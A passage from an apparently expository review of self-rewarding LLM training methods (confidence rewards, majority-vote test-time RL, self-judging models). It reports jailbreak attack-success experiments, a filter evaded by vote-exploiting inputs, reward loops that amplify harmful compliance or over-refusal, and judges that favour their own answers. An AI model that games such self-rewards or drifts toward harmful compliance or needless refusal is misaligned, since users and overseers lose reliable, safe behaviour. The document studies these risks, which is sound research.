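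### Two versions, two readings

Van Niekerk and colleagues interpreted the result differently in successive versions of their paper. In the first, from July 2025, they took the 63 per cent to mean that RLSF had strengthened an overcautious bias the model already had. They suspected that a model with other biases could get worse in the same way, but said testing this was beyond the scope of their work. They also warned that RLSF may reinforce harmful behaviour from earlier training data if the prompts elicit it.

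In the later version, which van Niekerk's website lists under 2026, van Niekerk and colleagues say the same result suggests an improvement in safety. They cite the win rates near 50 per cent as evidence that RLSF does not amplify safety-related biases and could be added safely to production systems. They replace the warning about harmful behaviour with the one about drift over repeated rounds. They also propose repeated rounds as future work, hoping that better calibration in one round will give better labels in the next.

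On both readings, the model was already cautious and RLSF made it more so. The readings differ on whether that is good. The win rate can't show which is right, because it doesn't show which requests the model refused, or even that the model became more cautious. But if RLSF did strengthen caution, the first reading better predicts how it would affect other models. A confidence score doesn't measure whether caution is appropriate, so if it rewards refusals because the model is sure of them, it would also reward compliance in a model that is sure of complying.

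The claim that RLSF is safe to add to other training is based on the two results near 50 per cent, both from training on questions about arithmetic and common sense. Ten responses to an arithmetic question will rarely include a harmful one, so the ranking almost never compared harmful responses with harmless ones. The results are mild evidence that training on such questions has no large side effects on safety. They don't weaken the first version's warning, which concerned prompts that do elicit harm.

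RLSF's way of generating responses could make such prompts matter more. Wang and Zhou forced ten different first tokens because responses from ordinary sampling began too similarly. Suppose a model starts 99 per cent of its responses to dangerous requests with "I", as in "I cannot help with that". RLSF would still make nine of its ten responses start with something else, and some of those might comply. A response that users would almost never see could then enter the comparisons and win if its confidence score were high enough.

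That score is also harder to interpret outside arithmetic. The final answer to a sum is a number, and the gap between the top two tokens shows how sure the model is of it. A response to a question about weapons may run to several paragraphs and have no final answer. Even when there is one, the score ignores everything before it, so a response that includes a racist joke before answering "64" could score as highly as one that doesn't.

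### Confidence as the reward on dangerous requests

The closest later test rewards confidence on prompts that elicit harm, though it does not use RLSF. *Safety Instincts* (Shen, Zhao and colleagues, 2025) first measured how confident four models were in their responses to jailbreaks, which are prompts written to get around a model's safety training. It used entropy, averaged over the whole response, which is lower when the model puts most of its probability on a few next tokens. In all four models, refusals had lower entropy than harmful responses, with averages of 0.48 and 1.16 for Llama 3.1 8B.

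Shen and colleagues suggest that this comes from earlier safety training. The models had produced many refusals during that training, so they had a few familiar phrases for refusing, while harmful responses required less familiar text.

The overlap between the two groups gives a rough value for q, the share of mixed pairs in which the label favours the harmful response. In Llama 3.1 and a 3-billion-parameter version of Qwen 2.5, the averages were about one standard deviation apart. If the scores follow bell curves of equal width, the harmful response would have the higher confidence in about a quarter of mixed pairs, so training on confidence should reduce harm. Rewarding uncertainty instead would raise q to three quarters and should increase harm, while a random reward should have no effect on harm.

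Shen and colleagues tried all of these on the two models. They used 15,000 unlabelled prompts and rewarded each response by how its entropy compared with that of other responses to the same prompt. The table shows the attack success rate (ASR), the share of harmful test prompts that the model answered harmfully, averaged over 20 kinds of jailbreak.

| Reward during training | Llama 3.1 8B | Qwen 2.5 3B |
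|---|---|---|
| No further training | 15.7% | 15.3% |
| Confidence (low entropy) | 0.9% | 1.3% |
| Random | 14.8% | 15.1% |
| Uncertainty (high entropy) | 27.9% | 23.7% |

All three results went in the predicted direction. The last row is the most relevant to the warning about RLSF, because the reward came entirely from the model, without any labels, and harmful responses became more common. The case is still artificial, since Shen and colleagues reversed the reward on purpose. The model's mathematics and coding also got worse, so part of the increase in harmful responses may reflect general damage.

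As training with the confidence reward went on, the Qwen model with 7 billion parameters sometimes refused harmless questions, and its mathematics scores rose at first and then began to fall. With a very weak penalty for drifting, the model resisted almost every attack but lost 5.6 points on a test of general reasoning and 3.7 on a coding test. Shen and colleagues therefore recommend stopping early or keeping a moderate penalty.

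If the reward favours familiar phrases in general, rather than refusals of dangerous requests in particular, we would expect over-refusal. *Two is better than one* (2026) reports supporting evidence from a model trained only on self-certainty, a related reward that grows as the model's next-token probabilities move away from an even spread. The model ended up producing templates of about 100 tokens with very low entropy. A stock refusal is a template of this kind, and a model that gave it in response to every request would have an ASR of zero. Shen and colleagues' models kept or slightly improved most of their scores at the recommended settings, so they had not collapsed in this way, but the same pressure may explain some of their resistance to attack.

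### The case that remains untested

All four models used by Shen and colleagues had already received safety training from their developers. They were more confident in refusals because earlier training, much of it based on human judgement, had made refusal familiar. The warning in the first version of the RLSF paper concerns a model in which harmful behaviour is the familiar response.

Other work gives good reason to expect the opposite result there. *How Far Can Unsupervised RLVR Scale LLM Training?* (2026) shows mathematically that rewarding low entropy raises the probability of responses the model already favours, whatever they are. *Breaking the Self-Confirming Loop* (2025) reports the corresponding problem in arithmetic. High confidence makes the rewards more accurate when the model's favourite answer is right, but makes the error worse when that answer is wrong. During training, the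 rewards drifted towards crediting wrong answers. In its account of RLSF and similar methods, the survey *From Passive Metric to Active Signal* (2026) repeats the concern that miscalibrated confidence can reinforce errors.

No published experiment appears to have applied RLSF to a model that gives confident, harmful responses, using prompts that elicit them. The early Mistral model that complied with unsafe XSTest questions would be a natural candidate. Researchers would first need to check whether its harmful responses have higher confidence scores than its refusals, since a model can comply often without especially high confidence. They could then train it for one round and count harmful responses and needless refusals before and after.

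## Rewarding the majority answer: test-time reinforcement learning

Researchers have tried something close to the missing experiment, using votes instead of confidence. Test-time reinforcement learning (TTRL) rewards responses that agree with the model's own majority vote. In *Amplification Effects in Test-Time Reinforcement Learning*, Khattar, Rashid and colleagues (2026) mixed harmful requests into the training questions and compared how often the models responded harmfully before and after training. Harmful responses became rarer in most runs, including one in which about three quarters of responses were harmful at the start. This is probably because of how a program counts votes when a response has no final answer.

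### How a vote becomes a reward

*TTRL* (Zuo, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) introduced test-time reinforcement learning to improve a model on test questions that come without answers. For each question, the model generates a group of responses, 64 in Khattar and colleagues' experiments. A program extracts the final answer from each response and uses the most frequent one as the label. Responses with that answer get a reward of 1 and the rest get 0. Training makes the rewarded responses more likely, and the next step takes the majority answer from the updated model's responses.

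The usual training algorithm, group relative policy optimisation (GRPO), compares each reward with the average for the same question. If 40 of 64 responses agree, the average is 0.625, so each majority response scores 0.375 above average and each of the others scores 0.625 below. If all 64 agree, every reward equals the average and the question has no effect on training. So if a model complies with a harmful request every time, and all its responses count as the same answer, it would learn nothing from that request.

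The majority vote in TTRL ranks responses even though the method uses no preference pairs or reward model, because each response in the majority counts as better than each one outside it. Wang, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *On the Reliability of Majority-Vote Pseudo-Labels in Test-Time Reinforcement Learning*, build pairs from votes in this way and train on them with DPO. Majority voting therefore raises the same worry as ranking by confidence.

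TTRL is a harsher test than the published experiments with Reinforcement Learning from Self-Feedback in two respects. TTRL takes its votes from the current model rather than a frozen copy, so a change in the model's behaviour also changes the next labels. Voting also amplifies a narrow lead. If a model gives one of two answers 55 per cent of the time, that answer wins about 79 per cent of votes among 64 responses, and it wins more often as the model gives it more often.

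### Harmful requests among the maths problems

Khattar and colleagues trained five instruction-tuned models, two from the Qwen 2.5 family and three from the Llama 3 family, with 0.5 to 8 billion parameters. They combined maths problems from AMC, a set of American competition questions, with about 50 jailbreak prompts, equal to 60 per cent of the number of maths problems. Each run used jailbreak prompts from one of three collections: JailbreakV-28k, WildJailbreak, or what they call Llama artifacts, a set of prompts tuned to get past the safety training of Llama 3 8B.

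The training included no penalty for drifting from the original model. Afterwards, the researchers gave each model other prompts from the same collection, and a classifier model, Llama Guard 3, labelled the responses safe or unsafe. The table gives the ASR before and after training.

| Model | JailbreakV-28k | WildJailbreak | Llama artifacts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen 0.5B | 27% → 5% | 41% → 3% | 74% → 0% |
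| Qwen 1.5B | 22% → 10% | 36% → 2% | 82% → 94% |
| Llama 1B | 9% → 2% | 6% → 1% | 18% → 0% |
| Llama 3B | 5% → 1% | 35% → 16% | 8% → 0% |
| Llama 8B | 1% → 1% | 3% → 0% | 90% → 88% |

ASR fell in 13 of the 15 cases, stayed at 1 per cent in one, and rose only for Qwen 1.5B on the Llama artifacts.

When Khattar and colleagues trained the same models on maths alone, ASR changed by at most six points in 14 of 15 cases, which agrees with the small effects that van Niekerk and colleagues found after training on arithmetic. Most of the larger falls in the table therefore seem to come from the added jailbreaks. The exception is Llama 3B on WildJailbreak, where maths alone reduced ASR from 35 to 5 per cent, a bigger drop than when jailbreaks were included.

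Small differences in the table call for some caution, because the same untrained models scored differently in the two experiments. Llama 1B started at 18 per cent on the Llama artifacts in this experiment but at 0 in the maths-only one. Qwen 1.5B started at 82 per cent in one and 76 in the other. Qwen's 12-point rise is larger than that 6-point gap, but it is one result from one model.

### Does training reinforce the dominant behaviour?

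Khattar and colleagues conclude that TTRL reinforces whichever behaviour dominates on the added prompts, refusal or compliance. Their results support this for refusal but not for compliance. In 12 cases, fewer than half of the responses were harmful at the start, and ASR fell in 11 of them and stayed at 1 per cent in the other. In the three cases where most responses were harmful at the start, ASR rose in one, fell slightly in another, and fell from 74 per cent to 0 in the third. Predicting a fall every time would have been right in 13 of the 15 cases, while predicting that the dominant behaviour would grow would have been right in 12.

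They attribute the difference to how the program extracts an answer. It takes the last token of each response as the label, which makes sense for a sum but not for a paragraph. Refusals tend to end in the same few words, so they share a label. Harmful responses vary much more, so their votes are split among many labels.

Suppose that 47 of 64 responses are harmful and 17 are refusals, close to the starting proportions for Qwen 0.5B on the Llama artifacts. If 12 of the refusals end in the same word, and no ending occurs in more than 5 of the harmful responses, that word wins the vote with 12 of 64. Training rewards those 12 responses and makes the other 52 less likely. In the earlier calculation of the odds of harm, this means that every comparison between one of those 12 refusals and a harmful response favours the refusal, even though harmful responses outnumber refusals by almost three to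 one.

The vote therefore measures how uniform the wording is, not whether a response is correct or safe. Refusals benefited here because these models refuse in stock phrases. If a model complied with harmful requests in stock phrases and varied the wording of its refusals, the vote would favour the harmful responses instead.

This account fits the fall from 74 per cent to 0, but it doesn't explain why Qwen 1.5B went the other way on the same collection. Its harmful responses may have had more uniform endings, which someone could check by counting them. In a preliminary test that complicates the explanation, Khattar and colleagues changed the program so that every response without a number received the same blank label. A refusal and a harmful response would then usually agree, so uniform wording should no longer matter. Yet in Qwen 1.5B, ASR on JailbreakV-28k still fell, and it fell further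 as they added more jailbreaks, though this pattern did not hold for every model and collection. One possible reason is that harmful instructions often contain numbers, such as quantities or numbered steps, so they would not receive the blank label and would lose the vote when that label was the most common.

Damage to the models may also explain some of the falls. During training, Llama 1B often responded to maths problems with a stock sentence saying the answer was 0, and its maths accuracy after training with WildJailbreak was 1.2 per cent. A safety judge would mark such a sentence as harmless whatever the request. But general damage is a poor explanation for Qwen 0.5B's fall to 0, because its maths accuracy rose from 8.0 to 13.3 per cent in that run.

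### Lost maths accuracy, and harm from harmless prompts

Adding jailbreaks reduced the benefit of TTRL for maths in all 15 cases, even though Khattar and colleagues trained for 350 steps instead of 250 so that the models would see as many maths problems as before. Qwen 1.5B improved from 24.0 to 37.7 per cent when it trained on maths alone, but only to between 32.3 and 36.0 per cent with jailbreaks added. In eight of their nine runs with jailbreaks, the Llama models ended up less accurate than before TTRL. Llama 8B fell from 6.5 per cent to 0 with the Llama artifacts, but rose to 14.0 per cent with maths alone.

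In another experiment, Khattar and colleagues replaced the jailbreaks with 50 harmless requests from UltraFeedback, a collection of ordinary instructions. The next table compares ASR on JailbreakV-28k for all three kinds of training.

| Model | Before training | Maths alone | Maths and jailbreaks | Maths and harmless requests |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen 0.5B | 27% | 24% | 5% | 38% |
| Qwen 1.5B | 22% | 21% | 10% | 25% |
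| Llama 1B | 9% | 7% | 2% | 22% |
| Llama 3B | 4–5% | 4% | 1% | 20% |
| Llama 8B | 1% | 1% | 1% | 3% |

ASR rose in all five models after training with harmless requests. The increases for Qwen 1.5B and Llama 8B were small, but Llama 3B's ASR rose from 4 to 20 per cent, and the maths-only column shows no such increase. Maths accuracy was again lower than after training on maths alone, by 0.4 to 14.6 points.

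Khattar and colleagues suggest that rewarding the models for following instructions also made them more willing to follow harmful ones. They cite earlier research in which ordinary instruction tuning made models less safe. The rewards only weakly support this explanation. If all the responses to a harmless request comply with it, the vote separates them by their last word, not by whether they comply. The refusals may have weakened for another reason, such as general drift in a model that had no penalty for drifting.

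Whatever the mechanism, training on the model's own votes made harmful responses more common, even though nobody had supplied a harmful request or reversed a reward. This is the study's closest result to the amplification that van Niekerk and colleagues warned about. It also means a developer cannot make TTRL safe just by removing harmful prompts from the training data.

Khattar and colleagues tested a simple filter that gave no reward when the winning label was not a number. With plain jailbreaks, ASR then stayed about the same in Qwen 0.5B, the only model for which they show the result, and the model kept its improvement in maths. Inputs written to exploit the vote increased harmful responses more than plain jailbreaks did, and they got past the filter. The researchers do not report testing the filter on harmless requests. It should reject most of those too, but it can require a number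 only because the useful training here consists of problems with numerical answers.

### Why more votes cannot correct a wrong majority

Other researchers have studied voting on maths and multiple-choice questions, where they can check whether the winning answer is right. Wang and colleagues separate two causes of a wrong label. The wrong answer may be the model's most likely answer, in which case it would win even with unlimited votes. Or the right answer may be the most likely, but the sample contains more copies of the wrong one by chance.

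For a question with two possible answers, let V be the chance that the sample elects the answer the model favours less. The chance of a wrong label is then V if the model's favourite is right, and 1 − V if it is wrong. Wang and colleagues show that V shrinks rapidly with the number of votes:

V ≤ e^(−2m(ρ − 1/2)²)

where m is the number of votes and ρ is the share of the model's responses that are correct.

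If 60 per cent of responses to a question are correct, a majority vote picks the wrong answer 32 per cent of the time with 5 votes, but about 5 per cent of the time with 65. If 40 per cent are correct, the same increase in votes raises the chance of a wrong label from 68 to 95 per cent. As votes are added, the share of wrong labels over a whole set of questions approaches the share of questions for which the model's most likely answer is wrong, and adding more cannot reduce it further.

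Bad luck in the sample corresponds to random noise in preference labels. When the model's most likely answer is wrong, the mistake can become a systematic labelling error if it recurs across similar questions. The same applies to harm if harmful and harmless responses are counted as two answers. When a program counts endings instead, as in Khattar and colleagues' experiments, more votes show more reliably which ending is most common.

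The size of the majority doesn't show which kind of error has occurred. *What If Consensus Lies?* (2026) warns that voting can amplify noise when agreement is weak, and proposes stricter conditions for accepting a majority. These conditions should remove many of the unlucky samples. But a model that strongly favours a wrong answer produces a large majority, which passes any such condition. Wang and colleagues argue that detecting this case generally requires information from outside the model. In *Tool Verification for Test-Time Reinforcement Learning*, Liao, Röhrich and colleagues (2026) get this information by checking answers with an external tool, which can overturn a popular wrong answer. Such a check is much harder to build for harmfulness than for arithmetic.

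Voting also discards information about minority answers. *Distribution-Aware Reward Estimation for Test-Time Reinforcement Learning* (2026) points out that one of these answers may be correct on complex problems, because the majority can reflect a systematic bias.

Wang and colleagues trained Qwen 2.5 1.5B on its own majority answers to AIME 2025, a set of 30 difficult competition problems. The model initially answered 0.8 per cent correctly, and nearly every majority label was wrong. As training continued, its responses came to agree almost completely, while its accuracy fell to zero. The drop in accuracy was small because the model started so low, but someone who could see only the votes would have seen it become steadily more certain.

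### How early the winner emerges

If two answers start close together, chance can decide which one training reinforces. In *The Race Is Decided Early!*, Hwang, Park and colleagues (2026) simulated a question with ten possible answers, two of them nearly tied for the lead. The answer that started in second place won in 30 per cent of runs. Once either answer had a clear lead, each further reward tended to widen it, so luck mattered only near the beginning.

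The runner-up's chance of overtaking the leader depends on how far behind it starts, relative to the noise from early votes. In Hwang and colleagues' basic model, the leader loses 16 per cent of the time if its lead equals one standard deviation of that noise, and 2 per cent of the time if it equals two. Larger training steps increase the noise and make the leader more likely to lose. In a real network, answers also share weights, so a change to one answer affects the others. When training makes the losing answers less likely, it can also lower the probability of a leader that shares more weights with them.

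Hwang and colleagues tested these predictions on multiple-choice questions with three language models. They counted a question as decided once the model gave one answer a probability of 95 per cent. In the sets they kept training for 300 steps, no other answer overtook the winner on any of the 1,792 decided questions.

Their questions had one-token answers, so the results may not carry over to whole paragraphs. If they do, the same model could settle on refusals in one run and on harmful responses in another. Khattar and colleagues give one figure for each model and collection, so their results don't show how often another run would have gone the other way.

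### Correct answers that disappear

Reinforcing an early majority answer can also make a model stop solving problems it could already solve. Lin, Kuai and colleagues (2026), in *Detecting and Mitigating the Correct-Answer Extinction Window in Test-Time Reinforcement Learning*, tracked individual maths problems while three models trained on them. The models solved 44.5 per cent of the problems reliably from start to finish. They began well but got much worse on 21.6 per cent, and went from failure to success on only 0.7 per cent. The imbalance was greatest for Llama 3.2 3B on MATH-500, a set of 500 competition problems, where the model got much worse on 53.8 per cent and went from failure to success on 0.2 per cent.

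These figures exaggerate the imbalance. A problem that began at 50 per cent accuracy or higher counted as degraded if it lost more than 20 points, but a problem counted as learned only if it rose from below 15 per cent to at least 50. The numbers for Llama also conflict with its overall accuracy, which Lin and colleagues say rose from 43.9 to 52.1 per cent. The category thresholds and the average loss of 63 points on degraded problems imply that Llama's final accuracy was at most about 45 per cent. The overall figure may come from an earlier point in training. The loss of correct answers is probably real, but its size is uncertain.

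The loss of correct answers is consistent with early competition between answers. Among the MATH-500 problems that Llama eventually got wrong, the correct answer won about 58 per cent of votes at the start and almost none in the last third of training. Lin and colleagues found a warning sign that can be measured without knowing the correct answers. This is the flip rate, the share of problems whose winning answer changes from one step to the next. It rose while answers were competing and dropped once one had taken over, before the fall in accuracy was visible. When they used it to weaken or skip doubtful updates and to keep some reward for popular minority answers, the share of problems on which Llama got worse, including those with smaller declines, fell from 60.2 to 28.0 per cent.

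### When wrong votes cancel out

Wilson, Huang and Huang (2026) give a more favourable account of voting in *Wrong Votes, Right Gradients*. They point out that TTRL in one case raised the majority-vote accuracy of a 7-billion-parameter Qwen model on MATH-500 from 66.4 to 85.2 per cent. This gain would be hard to explain if training only reinforced the model's most common answer to each question, because majority answers that started out wrong would stay wrong.

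They attribute this to all questions sharing the same weights. Each training step sums the changes from every question in a batch. Correct labels tend to push the weights in a common direction, so their effects add up, while wrong labels on unrelated maths problems push in different directions and mostly cancel.

They tested this on a 4-billion-parameter Qwen model with 256 questions in each step. In the first batch, the majority answer was wrong on 76 questions that the model could have learned from with correct labels. The combined update still made correct answers more likely on 82 per cent of these. A question's own label accounted for less than 1 per cent of the change in the model's responses to it, so the other questions outweighed the wrong label.

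Wilson and colleagues then introduced errors into correct labels and measured the cosine between the resulting update and the correct one, which is 1 if the two point the same way, 0 if they are unrelated and −1 if they are opposed. Flipping up to 30 per cent of the labels at random left the estimated cosine at about 1. Errors that followed a shared rule had a much larger effect. When the flips penalised the longest correct responses and rewarded the shortest wrong ones, flipping 20 per cent of the labels reduced the cosine to 0.29, and at 31 per cent the update pointed slightly away from the correct direction.

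Training on correct labels still worked better than training on majority votes. After 20 steps, accuracy on single responses to MATH-500 had risen by 24 percentage points with votes and 26 with correct labels. The gap was larger for the majority answer among 64 responses, where accuracy rose from 74.7 per cent to 77.2 with votes and 84.5 with correct labels. Voting had mostly taught the model to give its majority answer more consistently. Wilson and colleagues trained only this one model, on maths alone, and note that Qwen models sometimes improve even when rewards are unrelated to correctness.

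Their findings are compatible with the losses that Lin and colleagues report, because the training conditions were very different. Wilson and colleagues used large batches of varied problems, and they expect errors to build up if training repeats the same problems. Lin and colleagues used 8 problems at a time and went through each set 30 or 60 times. Khattar and colleagues also used batches of 8, and their mixed runs must have repeated each prompt about 20 times, so wrong votes were less likely to cancel out.

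Responses to different harmful requests also have more in common than wrong answers to unrelated sums. A model can refuse very different requests in nearly the same words, so rewarding those words on one prompt makes them more likely on others. This may be why training on about 50 jailbreaks was enough to change how the models responded to unseen jailbreaks. If the winning responses were harmful and shared a stock opening or style, the effects of rewarding them would add up in the same way, and a larger batch would not cancel them.

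## The model as its own judge: self-rewarding language models

A model that reads both responses could tell a refusal from a harmful response, which a majority vote can't do because it only counts matching answers. In self-rewarding training, a model scores its own responses against written criteria and then learns from the scores. This made a large model better at following instructions, but the criteria did not cover harm, and the developers did not test the trained model for safety. The closest safety measurements are of systems that train on tasks they generate themselves. Those systems became less safe, though perhaps for reasons unrelated to self-judgement.

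### One round of the loop

Yuan, Pang and colleagues (2024), in *Self-Rewarding Language Models*, started with Meta's pre-trained Llama 2 70B. They first trained it on 3,200 instructions and answers from Open Assistant, a public collection of human-written conversations, and on 1,630 examples of how to grade a response. To make the grading examples, they had a model write scores and justifications for responses that people had already ranked, and kept the examples whose scores agreed with the human ranking.

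The loop then runs as follows:

1. A language model writes new prompts in the style of eight examples.
2. The model in training writes four responses to each prompt.
3. The same model scores each response out of five, three times over, and a program averages the scores.
4. The highest- and lowest-scoring responses become a preference pair, unless their scores are equal.
5. DPO training on these pairs produces the next model, which writes and scores the responses in the next round.

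In the main experiments, a separate, fixed model, Llama 2-Chat 70B, wrote the prompts, though Yuan and colleagues also showed that the model in training could write them. The first round produced 3,964 preference pairs and the second produced 6,942. During each round, another outside model, Anthropic's Claude 2, compared successive versions of the model to help decide when to stop training.

In self-rewarding language models, the judge changes with the policy, whereas the published experiments with Reinforcement Learning from Self-Feedback used a frozen copy as the judge. Yuan and colleagues wanted the judge to change because a frozen one cannot improve, but a changing judge's faults can also grow.

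### Better answers, longer answers

The table shows the model's results after training on human examples and after each of two rounds of self-rewarding. The win rate is the share of 805 test instructions on which GPT-4 preferred the model's response to one from GPT-4 Turbo. Agreement is the share of pairs of human-written responses that the model ranked in the same order as people did.

| Model | Win rate | Average length in characters | Agreement with people |
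|---|---|---|---|
| Trained on human examples | 9.9% | 1,092 | 78.7% |
| After one round | 15.4% | 1,552 | 80.4% |
| After two rounds | 20.4% | 2,552 | 81.7% |

A third round raised the win rate to 23.0 per cent, a smaller gain than before, and Yuan and colleagues expected further rounds to stop helping. Mathematics and logical reasoning improved little, which the researchers took as a sign that the training mainly helps a model use knowledge it already has.

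Most of the judge's skill comes from human labels. Agreement was 65.1 per cent without the 1,630 grading examples, which added almost 14 points, while two rounds of self-rewarding added 3. The share of the judge's five-out-of-five responses that people also ranked highest rose from 41.5 to 44.3 per cent, then fell to 43.2. The agreement test used responses that people had written, but in the loop the judge compares responses it wrote itself, and its accuracy on those could be quite different.

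Responses became 42 per cent longer in the first round and 64 per cent longer in the next, although the scoring criteria gave no points for length and, if anything, favoured concise responses. Longer responses may have covered more of the question, which did earn points. Yuan and colleagues acknowledge that length may also have influenced the win rate, since evaluators often rate longer responses higher.

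*Meta-Rewarding Language Models* (2024) repeats the method on Llama 3 8B with a control on response length. Over four rounds, the win rate rose from 23 to 35 per cent while the average response grew only from 1,899 to 2,005 characters, so the gains do not depend on ever longer responses. But developers can add such a control only for a trait they have noticed and can measure, and length is much easier to measure than harm.

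### No points for harmlessness

Yuan and colleagues say they want the model to write helpful and harmless responses, but their judge's instructions cover only helpfulness. A response earns one point for relevant information, another for addressing a substantial part of the question, and a third for answering its basic elements usefully. It earns a fourth for being clear, comprehensive, well organised and written in the voice of an AI assistant, and a fifth for expert knowledge and a close fit to the question.

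Suppose a user asks how to make a poison. A plain refusal addresses no part of the question and would score at most one point, while complete instructions could score all five. If the judge followed the criteria literally, q, the share of mixed pairs in which the label favours the harmful response, would be close to 1. A real judge might still mark the instructions down because of norms it had learned elsewhere, for example from the human rankings in Open Assistant. Yuan and colleagues did not measure which response the judge would prefer.

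A judge's labels can depend heavily on the wording of its prompt. When Yuan and colleagues gave the model a different five-point scale, before it had seen any grading examples, its agreement with people fell from 65.1 to 26.6 per cent. Guessing would give about 50 per cent, so many ties probably contributed to the low figure.

Choosing the best and worst of four responses also strengthens any bias in the judge. Suppose the judge prefers the harmful response in 55 per cent of mixed pairs (one harmful response and one harmless), and its rankings of four responses follow the same Bradley–Terry scores. The harmful response then wins about 59 per cent of the mixed pairs that reach training. With β at 0.1, the value Yuan and colleagues used, the harmful share of responses rises from 20 per cent to about 90 per cent under the formula for the ideal policy. With pairs drawn at random, it would rise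 to 65 per cent. Yuan and colleagues stopped training early, so the real shift would be smaller.

Their prompts probably included few harmful requests, because a safety-trained chat model wrote them in the style of ordinary Open Assistant instructions. That would limit the number of mixed pairs but would not guarantee safety. Khattar and colleagues found that training on harmless requests was enough to make all five models in their experiments more willing to respond harmfully.

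"Self-Rewarding Language Models" lists safety evaluation as future work, and the later conference version adds that safety criteria did not constrain the reward. Yuan and colleagues hope that safety could improve over the training rounds, since the judge gets better and might catch harder cases. That would require a judge that scores safety, but they measured general quality. Bai and colleagues found that reward models trained mainly on helpfulness judged harmlessness worse than chance, so a judge that gets better at assessing one may not get better at assessing the other. Anthropic's Constitutional AI addresses this problem by giving the judge written principles about harm.

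### Does a judge favour its own answers?

A judge may also have preferences that aren't in its instructions. One example is self-preference bias, a model's tendency to rate its own outputs above equally good ones from other sources. In Yuan and colleagues' loop, all four candidates come from the same model, so a preference for its own work cannot by itself determine which one it rates highest. But some causes of the bias would also affect comparisons between two of the model's own responses.

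One proposed cause of this bias is that the judge recognises its own text. *LLM Evaluators Recognize and Favor Their Own Generations* (2024) reports that the bias increases linearly with a model's ability to tell its own text from other text. If a judge simply favoured whatever it recognised as its own, it would favour all four candidates equally, because it generated all of them.

Familiarity would have more effect on the loop. Text is familiar to a model if the model gives it a high probability, which researchers measure as low perplexity. A judge that favours low perplexity would rank a model's typical responses above its unusual ones, whether or not they were better. There is some evidence of such a preference. *The Judge Is Not Impartial* (2026) compares models' rankings of their own answers to medical questions with those of outside judges. Every model ranked its own answer more favourably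 than the outside judges did, and hiding the models' names removed only about 8 per cent of the bias. The paper therefore describes the effect as an affinity for the model's own kind of output.

But familiarity does not fully explain self-preference. *Self-Preference Bias in Rubric-Based Evaluation of Large Language Models* (2026) compares how judges treat their own and other models' outputs at similar levels of perplexity, using a ratio that is 1 when there is no self-preference. Among the most familiar outputs, the ratio was still 1.48 on programming tasks, though only 1.03 on health questions. Some judges also underrate their own answers. In *UDA* (2025), judges' ratings of their own answers ranged from 38 per cent below other judges' ratings to 90 per cent above them.

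### When the model's own answer really is better

A strong model often prefers its own answers because they are better. To separate merit from bias, researchers need an independent standard of quality. *Beyond the Surface* (2025) uses reference judgements as that standard and measures bias as the difference between the scores a judge gives its own responses and the reference judgements of those responses.

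In *Do LLM Evaluators Prefer Themselves for a Reason?*, Chen, Wei and colleagues (2025) had 11 models from the Qwen, Llama and Gemma families compare their own responses with those of seven other models. The tasks were mathematics, factual questions and programming, all with checkable answers. Each judge compared every pair in both orders, without being told which models had written the responses.

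Most of the self-preference in strong models was justified. Models that were better at a task were also better at judging answers to it. In pairs with exactly one correct response, when the 72-billion-parameter Qwen 2.5 chose its own answer to a mathematics problem, that answer was right 97 per cent of the time. This figure was high because Qwen's answer was seldom the wrong one. When it was wrong, Qwen still chose it 86 per cent of the time in mathematics and 73 per cent on factual questions.

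This judge would therefore look very reliable on average across all pairs, even though it was systematically wrong on the questions it could not answer itself. Training would improve the model where it was already good and reinforce its mistakes elsewhere, much as in the earlier calculation, where labels favoured harm on only a fifth of the prompts.

Roytburg, Bozoukov and colleagues (2026), in *Are LLM Evaluators Really Narcissists?*, asked whether such errors depend on authorship. A model that cannot solve a problem may also fail to recognise the right solution, whoever wrote the wrong one. They therefore took questions on which the judge's own response was worse than a rival's, and replaced the judge's response with one from another model that was also worse than the rival's. If the judge prefers its own work because it wrote it, it should favour the replacement less often than it favoured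 its own response.

When Qwen 72B judged answers to factual questions it had got wrong, it gave its own answer an average 62 per cent chance of winning, compared with 43 per cent for other models' wrong answers. For Llama 3.1 8B, the two figures were almost equal, at 35.5 and 35.2 per cent. Across 37,448 comparisons, controlling for how judges rated other models' wrong answers accounted for 89.6 per cent of the apparent self-preference. The remaining self-preference was mostly in larger models, and about half of the individual results were still statistically significant.

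These results are somewhat uncertain because Qwen 72B got only 50 of the factual questions wrong, and other language models judged which response was better on open-ended tasks. Chen and colleagues found that asking the judge to reason before its verdict reduced harmful self-preference, but Roytburg and colleagues found that, with the control in place, it often increased the bias in Qwen models.

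In self-rewarding training, the cause of an error matters less than how often it happens, because DPO trains on a wrong label in the same way whether the judge favoured its own answer or missed the mistake. The control result suggests that missed mistakes are more common, and using a different model as judge would help only if that model had different weaknesses. For example, a model that has learned something false about a medicine may both write dangerous advice and score it highly.

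All of this evidence concerns correctness or general quality, so it doesn't show how often a judge would favour its own harmful response over its own harmless one, which is the value needed for q in the calculation.

### Does self-bias grow over the rounds?

*Pride and Prejudice* (2024) studies repeated self-judgement without updating the model's weights. The model writes a response, criticises it and revises it, and accepts the revision only if its own feedback rates the new version higher. The paper finds that self-bias grows over the rounds of refinement. A likely reason is that the process keeps both revisions that are better and revisions that the model wrongly judges to be better, so its ratings can rise faster than the quality of its responses.

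The same selection happens when self-rewarding training picks the highest-scoring of four responses, and DPO then makes similar responses more common. Yuan and colleagues did not track the gap between the model's scores for its own responses and an independent standard, so their results don't show whether self-bias grew. The judge's agreement with human rankings rose, which suggests it was not getting worse in general. The later models also had higher win rates when judged by GPT-4 and in a small blind comparison of responses to 50 instructions, which Yuan and colleagues judged themselves. But over the two rounds, accuracy fell by 2.6 to 4.4 points on three of their standard tests, which covered science, arithmetic and factual questions. A loop can evidently make responses more attractive to several kinds of judge while the model gets slightly worse at things the judge doesn't reward.

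### A guarantee about confidence

Fu and colleagues' theory uses log-probability as the reward, which is an extreme case of the bias towards familiar text. The judge in Yuan and colleagues' experiments instead assesses each response against criteria, so it can give a high score to a response that the model is unlikely to generate.

The theory describes the starting model with a number, κ, which is the average over prompts of 1 divided by the probability of the model's most likely response. If that probability is 1/2 for every prompt, κ is 2, and if it is 1/1,000, κ is 1,000. Fu and colleagues prove that a single round can fail when κ is about as large as the number of comparisons.

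Their main theorem covers T rounds with n comparisons each. Apart from logarithmic factors, the share of prompts on which the final model gives its favourite response a probability of 1 − δ or less is at most about

(1 / (γδ√n)) × [ 1/√c + √κ / (1 + √(nc))^((T−1)/2) ]

where c is the lowest probability that any model in the sequence gives its favourite response to any prompt, and γ is the smallest gap between the log-probabilities of the favourite and the runner-up. The theorem assumes that

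- c and γ are above zero;
- the network can represent the ideal policy;
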